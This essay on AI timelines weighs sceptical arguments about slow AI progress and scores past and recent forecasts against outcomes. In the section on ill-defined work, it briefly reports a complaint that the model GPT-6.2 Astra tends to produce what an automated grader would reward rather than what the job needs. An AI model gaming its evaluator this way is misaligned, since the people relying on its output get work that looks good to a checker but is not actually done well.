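In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, meaning jobs done entirely from a computer. He noted in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) that most people would find this estimate aggressive, and that economists such as William Nordhaus still thought it might take more than a century. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was a decade away. He called the remaining problems "tractable, but they're still difficult".

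Neither man doubts that machines will eventually be able to do the work. The philosopher Dan Williams calls views "responsible AI scepticism" if they accept AI's rapid progress but predict that the largest changes will come more slowly than AI companies expect. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to these views but admits that none of the arguments for them is decisive.

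### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs feedback on every attempt. Software can test a piece of code in seconds, but a publisher who takes on a new author waits two years to find out whether the book sells, and never learns how the rejected books would have done. Feedback on much professional work is similarly slow and incomplete, so sceptics expect models to keep improving at mathematics and programming while lagging behind at other work.

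Long tasks are harder to learn from even when software can check the result. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out in June 2025 that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In the same time, a model could make 720 attempts at a ten-second problem and learn something from each.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about training language models, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the parts of AI engineering where developers can measure the results, such as how fast a chip processes text or how much an answer costs. But he writes in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this progress "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". He says AI may never become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding.

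The main reply comes from Patel (2026), who argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers can measure general ability using proxies they can check, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how well it predicts text it has never seen. An algorithm that does well on these tests should also help with other tasks. For example, Google's researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple programming, and later became useful in many other fields.

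One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing the right measure is "most of the game of making AGI". If a measure is slightly wrong, training produces a model that is good at the measure but not at the job. Her argument would lead us to expect the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to produce what an automated grader would reward.

Patel's examples show that gains spread beyond the tasks used in training, but unevenly, and GPT-6 Astra is still far better at mathematics than at office tasks. Sceptics are probably right that AI will become good at ill-defined work later than at checkable work. But this would take decades only if ability at ill-defined work grew much more slowly, and nobody has yet measured that growth for more than a few months.

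### Learning on the job

Patel used to be one of the best-known sceptics. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up his transcripts and choose clips from his interviews, and rated their work five out of ten. He could have accepted that from a new employee, who would get better every month, but the models didn't. If Patel corrected one in the middle of a session, its work could improve for the rest of that session, but the next one began without the corrections. In June 2025 he called this lack of "continual learning" a huge bottleneck, and gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any office job as easily as a person.

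Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an argument based on what AI companies were buying. They were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel wrote that if AI were close to learning as people do, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". A system that could learn Excel at work wouldn't need a practice environment for it. The purchases are reasonable evidence that the companies did not expect such a system within a few months. They are weak evidence about 2029, because a company would still buy the environments if they improved the models it could sell in the meantime.

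The problem gets worse because models need much more experience than people. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, and GPT-6 Astra's training took roughly 1,000 times that many. If a model could learn at work but needed 100 times as many corrections as a person, a colleague who would correct a new employee five times would have to correct the model 500 times, and would surely give up before finishing.

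Copies of a model can share what they learn, which helps a lot. If 500 offices each correct the same mistake once, the developer has 500 corrections in a day. But sharing helps only with lessons that the offices have in common. One firm's history or one editor's taste comes up in only one office, so the others can't supply more examples of it.

Others think more of the same kind of progress will close the gap. Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that people also learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but that both weaknesses are shrinking. Kokotajlo expects companies to retrain models on records of their work, weekly at first and later daily. He also told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that limitations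 such as the need for so much data should disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over AI research.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the optimists some support, because Astra learned its games faster than people when software kept a condensed record of earlier moves. In 2025 Patel had doubted that such summaries could hold enough of what a worker picks up, at least outside programming. The summaries can work in games that are short and have fixed rules, but a job goes on for years and its rules change. Patel's doubt has held up better than the other sceptical claims from 2025. In November 2026 he said that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics "but it can't be my video editor".

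### Better models that never become general

Some sceptics think language models will keep improving without ever becoming strong AI. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in *A Bear Case* in early 2025 that "none of the currently known avenues of capability advancement are sufficient". He expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that work reliably in particular settings but fail outside them. He also expected models' performance on real work to fall further and further behind their test results.

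The gap Naam found between METR's trend and the companies' own data looks rather like what Ruthenis predicts. But for the prediction to hold, the gap would have to keep widening, and a few months of data aren't enough to show whether it will.

Another version of the argument is that current models lack the ability to have new ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a LessWrong dialogue, one participant argues that this ability is what people are asking about when they ask whether AGI is near. The other admits that his forecast depends heavily on whom he has talked to lately. He expects AGI to be decades away when he has been talking to his sceptical friends, and less than ten years away when he has been talking to Kokotajlo.

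Progress in mathematics has since weakened the claim considerably. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls asking Dario Amodei two years earlier why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models now do this routinely in mathematics. In early 2026, when AI began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, doubters could still say that perhaps nobody had tried those problems, or that a similar solution had already been published. Neither objection applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove.

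The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, makes a narrower claim that still stands. He agrees that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. Both can be right, but what matters for strong AI is how much originality ordinary skilled work requires. Very few accountants or lawyers start a new field, but many notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. The useless test designs that METR got from models suggest that AI is still poor at this more modest kind of originality too.

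### Would a missing idea mean a long wait?

Several well-known researchers think strong AI needs a new approach. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years (Voss, 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answers the title's question with "Probably so".

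Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* and the person to whom Marcus was replying, returned to the subject in spring 2026. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long the new idea would take. To estimate this he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a number of years will last about as many again. We can write it as:

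P(new idea within t years) = t / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last idea of the same importance. The transformer dates from 2017, so a is 9, and the chance of an equally important idea is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a is 16 for an advance that large, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years and 50% after 16.

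| Size of the missing idea | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 2029 | 2035 |
| As big as deep learning | About 2031 | 2042 |

Alexander considers two reasons why the wait might be longer. The first is that the easiest ideas may already have been found. He replies that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI will soon help them. The second is that a new idea would need time to develop, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that most of those years were spent building up computing power, which companies now have. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried alternatives that researchers had already proposed.

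His calculation shows that AI could be worth worrying about in our lifetimes even if it needs a new idea, but that need could still delay it. His dates for a 25% chance match those optimists expect from language models, but the optimists' dates are medians. A forecaster who is sure that AI needs an idea as big as deep learning should have a median no earlier than 2042, close to Erdil's original date. If strong AI needs two such ideas, one building on the other, the median is later still. Assuming only a few months of confusion also seems optimistic, since a proposal that looks promising in a small experiment can take years to work at full scale.

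Readers disagreed about continual learning. Some argued that companies can't convert a model trained to imitate text into one that keeps learning, and would have to build such a system from scratch. Others thought the obstacle was commercial, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would lose everything that copy had learned whenever the developer released a better model. If the second group is right, companies could offer continual learning soon after it became worth the expense.

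Sceptics also argue that small improvements may not be enough, since nobody arrived at the aeroplane by improving carriages. But AI has often advanced through many small changes. Hobbyists competing to train a small GPT model as fast as possible cut the time by a factor of 15, using 21 innovations. Even the transformer combined ideas that other researchers had already tried, and Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. If the next big idea is also a new combination of existing ones, AI might be well placed to find it, because in mathematics it is best at combining known results.

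Ruthenis thinks current methods will fail, but he guessed that someone would find the missing piece in the 2030s. He didn't expect it to take 50 years unless a ban or a catastrophe intervened.

### Will GPT-8 still have weaknesses?

The forum post *GPT-8 may not be ASI*, which imagines equal jumps up to GPT-8, uses mathematics as an example of how each generation could fix the last one's weaknesses and still have its own. GPT-4 makes too many errors per step to manage a long calculation. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 200-step calculation is correct only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The imagined GPT-5 can follow chains of steps that resemble its training data, but not unfamiliar combinations. GPT-6 can translate a problem into a more convenient form, but needs a trillion examples to learn how. GPT-7 can improve on its own output by searching through millions of possible steps. GPT-8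 is essentially GPT-7 running up to a billion times faster, but it still depends on GPT-5's technique and so makes the same occasional errors.

The details were too pessimistic. The imagined GPT-8 can't solve half of the Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians have to finish those with its help. AI has already solved at least two of the six that were open, and OpenAI's models have only reached GPT-6. The general pattern has been more accurate, since GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger than GPT-4 but still has obvious weaknesses.

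Superintelligence, as *My AI Opinions* uses the term, requires AI to beat the best people at everything, so its date depends on whichever skill comes last, even if AI masters many single skills quickly. Alexander does offer a reason to expect the last gaps to close quickly. He notes that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the distance from an expert to the greatest genius is smaller. AI took less than two years to go from its first win against a Go professional to beating the world's best player, and nine years to go from its first tournament win against a chess grandmaster to beating the world champion.

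Strong AI can tolerate a few gaps, and a simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of intellectual work and GPT-4 falls short of skilled people at 900 of them. Each new generation fixes a fixed share of the gaps and adds ten new ones:

gaps in the next model = gaps in this model × (1 − share fixed) + 10

| Share of gaps fixed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 | GPT-7 | GPT-8 | GPT-9 |
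|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 900 | 280 | 94 | 38 | 21 | 16 |
| 50% | 900 | 460 | 240 | 130 | 75 | 48 |

The gaps never disappear in either row, so no model in the series becomes superintelligent. But if a model can fall short at up to 50 kinds of work and still count as strong AI, strong AI arrives with GPT-7 in the upper row and GPT-9 in the lower one, so it comes before GPT-8 only in the upper row. *GPT-8 may not be ASI* gives a good reason not to assume that GPT-8 will be superintelligent, but it doesn't say how quickly the gaps close, so it leaves the claim about strong AI open.

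### Automating the economy piece by piece

Erdil expects later dates for three reasons. He sees no trend that would lead to AI automating everything within two or three years. He expects AI agents to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as moving about or using common sense, are often the hardest for machines. He also doubts that there could be a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself very far using only the chips and data that companies already have. Without one, AI would have to spread through the economy one kind of work at a time, as people built robots and gathered data from workplaces.

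The training industry already works in this piecemeal way. Lambert reports that many companies selling practice environments have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, and that researchers think much of what they buy is very poor. The poor quality makes him optimistic, because better environments should be easy enough to make. But the demand for these environments also supports Erdil's view, since it means that models still learn many skills from separate environments that somebody has to design.

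The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) replies that people with later dates dispute this step because they think progress outside AI research depends on collecting data from other fields. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who thought AI would excel there and stall elsewhere.

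Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers nearly as productive as they report. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. From this he infers a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, provided, but 1.3 is still far below seven.

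The part of Erdil's case about robots matters least for when strong AI will arrive, since strong AI doesn't have to do physical work. The part about data matters much more, because companies might have to put AI into office jobs to collect knowledge that experienced workers never wrote down.

In *What are we scaling?* (2025), Patel once measured how much AI was missing by comparing the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn with the far smaller amount that AI companies earn. He didn't think slow adoption could explain the gap, because an AI as good as a person would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files in minutes, and the employer wouldn't have to guess how good it was, as they do with a human applicant. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, which is still only 0.5% of $20 trillion in wages. That share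 is growing fast, but for now it supports the sceptics.

### Which sceptics have changed their dates?

Patel has changed his mind more than anyone. In late 2025 he predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he now expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reasons were how quickly AI has progressed in mathematics and how similar he thinks AI research is to the kind of mathematics that AI does well.

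Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. His median for full automation is 2040, about five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for automating remote work. His forecast has probably shifted by more than those five years, because full automation should be harder than automating remote work. He gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil says that "the evidence we have is not sufficient" for high confidence. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

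Tadepalli first endorsed METR's finding that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, but gradually grew less comfortable with it. He thinks people have moved their dates too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates are roughly right but came late. In his view, many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

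Patel still complains that models can't learn a job, and he still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, worse than people at almost everything. But he now expects AI to find the solution. He thinks that once "a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8" can do AI research, it will make as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and general ability will follow. If he is right, strong AI will arrive within a year after the model that automates AI research. If that model is GPT-7, strong AI could still come before GPT-8. If it is GPT-8, strong AI will come after GPT-8, as the sceptics expected, but decades sooner than they predicted.

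## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

For the first fifty years of AI research, the best-known forecasts gave dates for strong AI that were too early. Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and progress in mathematics surprised nearly all of them. The recent errors don't offset the early ones, because the early forecasts were about strong AI itself and most of the recent ones are about test scores, revenue or single problems.

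### The early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody in the twentieth century would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years.

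Minsky's deadline passed in 1978, Simon's in 1985 and Good's in 2000. Simon's forecast failed most clearly, because he gave a date without hedging. Good gave only slightly better than even odds, so the outcome counts less against him. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

These men weren't typical of their field. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. People repeat the bold forecasts that failed and forget the cautious ones, so the famous quotations make early researchers look like worse forecasters than they were.

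### Is strong AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, published since 1950 and gathered by two researchers. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

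Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they checked put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, came from a misread spreadsheet. They had reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 others fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date, and "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

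Armstrong then sorted the same predictions by the forecaster's field, for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The four groups differed, although 95 predictions is a small sample to split among them. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, as they were in Müller and Bostrom's survey. These differences don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

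The clustering is weaker than in the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, but it is still a bad sign. If forecasters were tracking real progress, the expected wait should have shortened over time. Someone who always says "twenty years" will predict 1990 in 1970, 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010. The 2030 forecast may turn out to be right, but that would not be evidence of skill.

Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but strong AI will arrive only once, and nobody has had any feedback on its date. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five cases closely, including the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. It concluded that experts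 were generally overconfident, and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Forecasts about smaller achievements can be checked sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. At least 24 people answered each question.

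Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the answers in February 2023. By his estimate the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that AI had reached ten. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. They were therefore roughly right about the overall pace of AI progress.

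They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and a forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore's method is a little unfair to them because he rounded most probabilities down, but there is little evidence in the result that they knew much about particular tasks.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the same survey in June 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. The 2022 survey, which asked the same questions, did far worse. Nine milestones on his list had come earlier than the 2022 median and none later. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

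| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
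| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2022 respondents gave dates that were years too late for some achievements that had already happened, including the poker victory. Being asked to forecast past events might have misled them, but ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

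Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. A researcher who thinks a task is hard but not impossible says "about six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If AI manages it in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five, although the reasoning was the same. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, which would mean forecasters kept to the same date, and six years, which would mean they kept to the same waiting time. If he is right, the 2016 group's good score was partly luck.

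Another result from 2016 suggests that the answers didn't come mainly from technical knowledge. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations, which should be better measures of expertise, made no clear difference.

### Why people dispute the scores

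Researchers answering the 2016 questionnaire estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly. If no leading laboratory has tried to master *Angry Birds*, the milestone might have been feasible for years, but a scorer who waits for a public result will judge the researchers' forecasts too optimistic.

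Scorers also disagree about how good a performance has to be to count as reaching a milestone. Levermore decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet earn high marks for a school essay, but Alexander decided a few months later that it could. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. One table lists them as reached in 2022 and 2021, respectively, and another lists them as not yet reached. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.19 before he changed his verdict on two milestones, according to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. With only 32 milestones, a few such decisions can change a forecast's score from good to mediocre.

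Even the forecast date for the school essay depends on who reports it. Alexander used 2023, the median answer to one form of the question, while the survey's published summary combined two forms and gave 2026. The researchers' forecast was exactly right by the 2023 date and three years too late by the 2026 date.

The last row of the table is much harder to dispute. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry more than forty years before AI proved theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, but AI proved such theorems first.

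### Mathematics

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an advance that nobody could date. They wrote that its age hinted that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". That was fair, since the proof took another fourteen years, but a machine helped find it, which they can't have expected.

Forecasts made much later also missed it. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues reported a year later that the LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

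AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median forecast, when OpenAI published its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists this result with two others from the same year, on the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. A computer has checked every step of the Riemann hypothesis proof (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

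A few of the researchers must have given much earlier dates than the median. In the 2016 survey, the forecast chance of AI proving publishable theorems by 2026 was 10%, which is respectable for something that seemed very unlikely. The answers from December 2024 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already released o1 and the event came less than two years later.

Todd thinks he went wrong because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which fill tests such as FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. That expectation was reasonable, and many sceptics relied on it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

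In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Someone could have predicted exactly when an AI would find a proof and still chosen a later date because journals are slow to publish.

### Todd's scoring of the last 18 months

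In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
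| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
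| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |

Todd's forecast for the programming test was well above the panel's average, and his forecast for the mathematics test was higher than most people's. AI still passed both about a year early. The outcomes for his other three formal forecasts, on time horizons, AI-assisted work and revenue, are within the ranges he gave or on course to be.

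According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

He blames his errors mainly on two things. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles every few months, the rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as the rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model gain two points and keeps expecting gains of two points will guess far too low once the score reaches 10%.

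The LEAP forecasts of time horizons fit his first explanation well. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists started from a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is one doubling about every seven months, which was the trend before 2024. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, they would have predicted more than six hours. Part of the miss came from the published starting point, which was out of date because METR had not yet added Anthropic's Mythos model.

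### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd says so, but the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI scored were much better. The median participant in that survey expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security, where the median forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. The median participant expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd did for a year later.

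At least one forecast was too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents to the same survey expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the actual best was 81%.

Todd's misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most of the measures rise together when AI improves faster, so six forecasts that were too low may reflect one mistake about the overall pace. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the result supports his March 2025 article, which readers had called hype. In his favour, he publishes his own bad numbers, and other people set most of the questions before anyone knew the answers. I think his conclusion is right about 2026, and about mathematics in particular, but "almost everyone" is too strong for 2025.

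*AI 2027* is a useful test because it contains many predictions with dates. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, estimated measurable progress at about 65% of that pace, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. At a 75% pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best reached 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the company earned about $20 billion. Company valuations reached the predicted levels months late, and AI sped up research less than the writers had expected. Growth in METR's time horizon almost exactly matched the trend the writers had meant to publish,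 but it was only 66% as fast as the trend in their graph, which contained an error.

An outsider would be freer to grade harshly, but missing by a quarter is a very good result for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. If progress had stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, its final phase, from automated coding to superintelligence, would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

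### Forecasts that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as failures:

- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years.
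- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success came in 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

The Ledger's editors pick the most attention-grabbing predictions, so we can't infer much about forecasters in general from a success rate of one in five. The one successful prediction was about a contest with clear rules and a score. Of the four that failed, Musk's was about general ability and the other three were about paid work. A radiologist's job includes much more than reading scans, so a forecaster like Hinton can be roughly right about how well AI will do a task and badly wrong about when it will replace the person who does it.

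Amodei's and Altman's failed forecasts also fit Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders. A forecast judged by its deadline fails if the event comes a year late, but the forecaster may still have understood the direction of AI better than a sceptic who expected the event in 2040. Musk's forecast was less accurate, because a year after his deadline no system is better than the smartest people at everything.

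Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts of its test results. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while". People used AI for slightly more of their work than forecasters expected, and spent far more on it than expected, but the change hardly shows in national statistics.

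Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would master mathematics and programming, but they were right that it would barely affect the economy at first. A forecaster who had known AI's test scores in advance might well have predicted a much larger effect on employment.

### Predictions tied to a model number

Some forecasters name a model instead of a year. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object lying on it moves too. He thought no text explained anything so obvious, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, by GPT-4, OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object.

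Models can also answer variations of LeCun's example that nobody has written down. This weakens an objection he could make, that the example had become text because people transcribed and discussed it. His mistake was to turn a plausible general view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, into a claim about one easy question. Using a very large model number also made the prediction sound bolder without making it more likely to be true.

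Marcus did better with GPT-4. In 2022 he offered to bet that it would still make the kinds of basic mistake he had found in earlier models, and that December, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, he correctly predicted that it would still invent facts and reason unreliably. Scott Alexander had argued that larger models would stop making the particular mistakes Marcus collected, and they largely did. Both could claim to be right, since a model can stop making particular mistakes and still make others of the same type.

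Markets on GPT-5 had clearer rules, but they tested how well traders could predict OpenAI's product names and announcements rather than AI progress. Those on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024 resolved to "No". A trader who correctly predicted when OpenAI's next very large model would be ready could still have lost money, because the company named it GPT-4.5. Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI depended on the launch announcement, and would probably have resolved the same way even if the model had been somewhat better.

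Altman's prediction from August 2025 has probably held up best. He said that GPT-6 discovering new science felt within reach, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result in the same month that it released GPT-6 Astra. But he was speaking loosely, and mathematics is the science in which AI least needs a laboratory.

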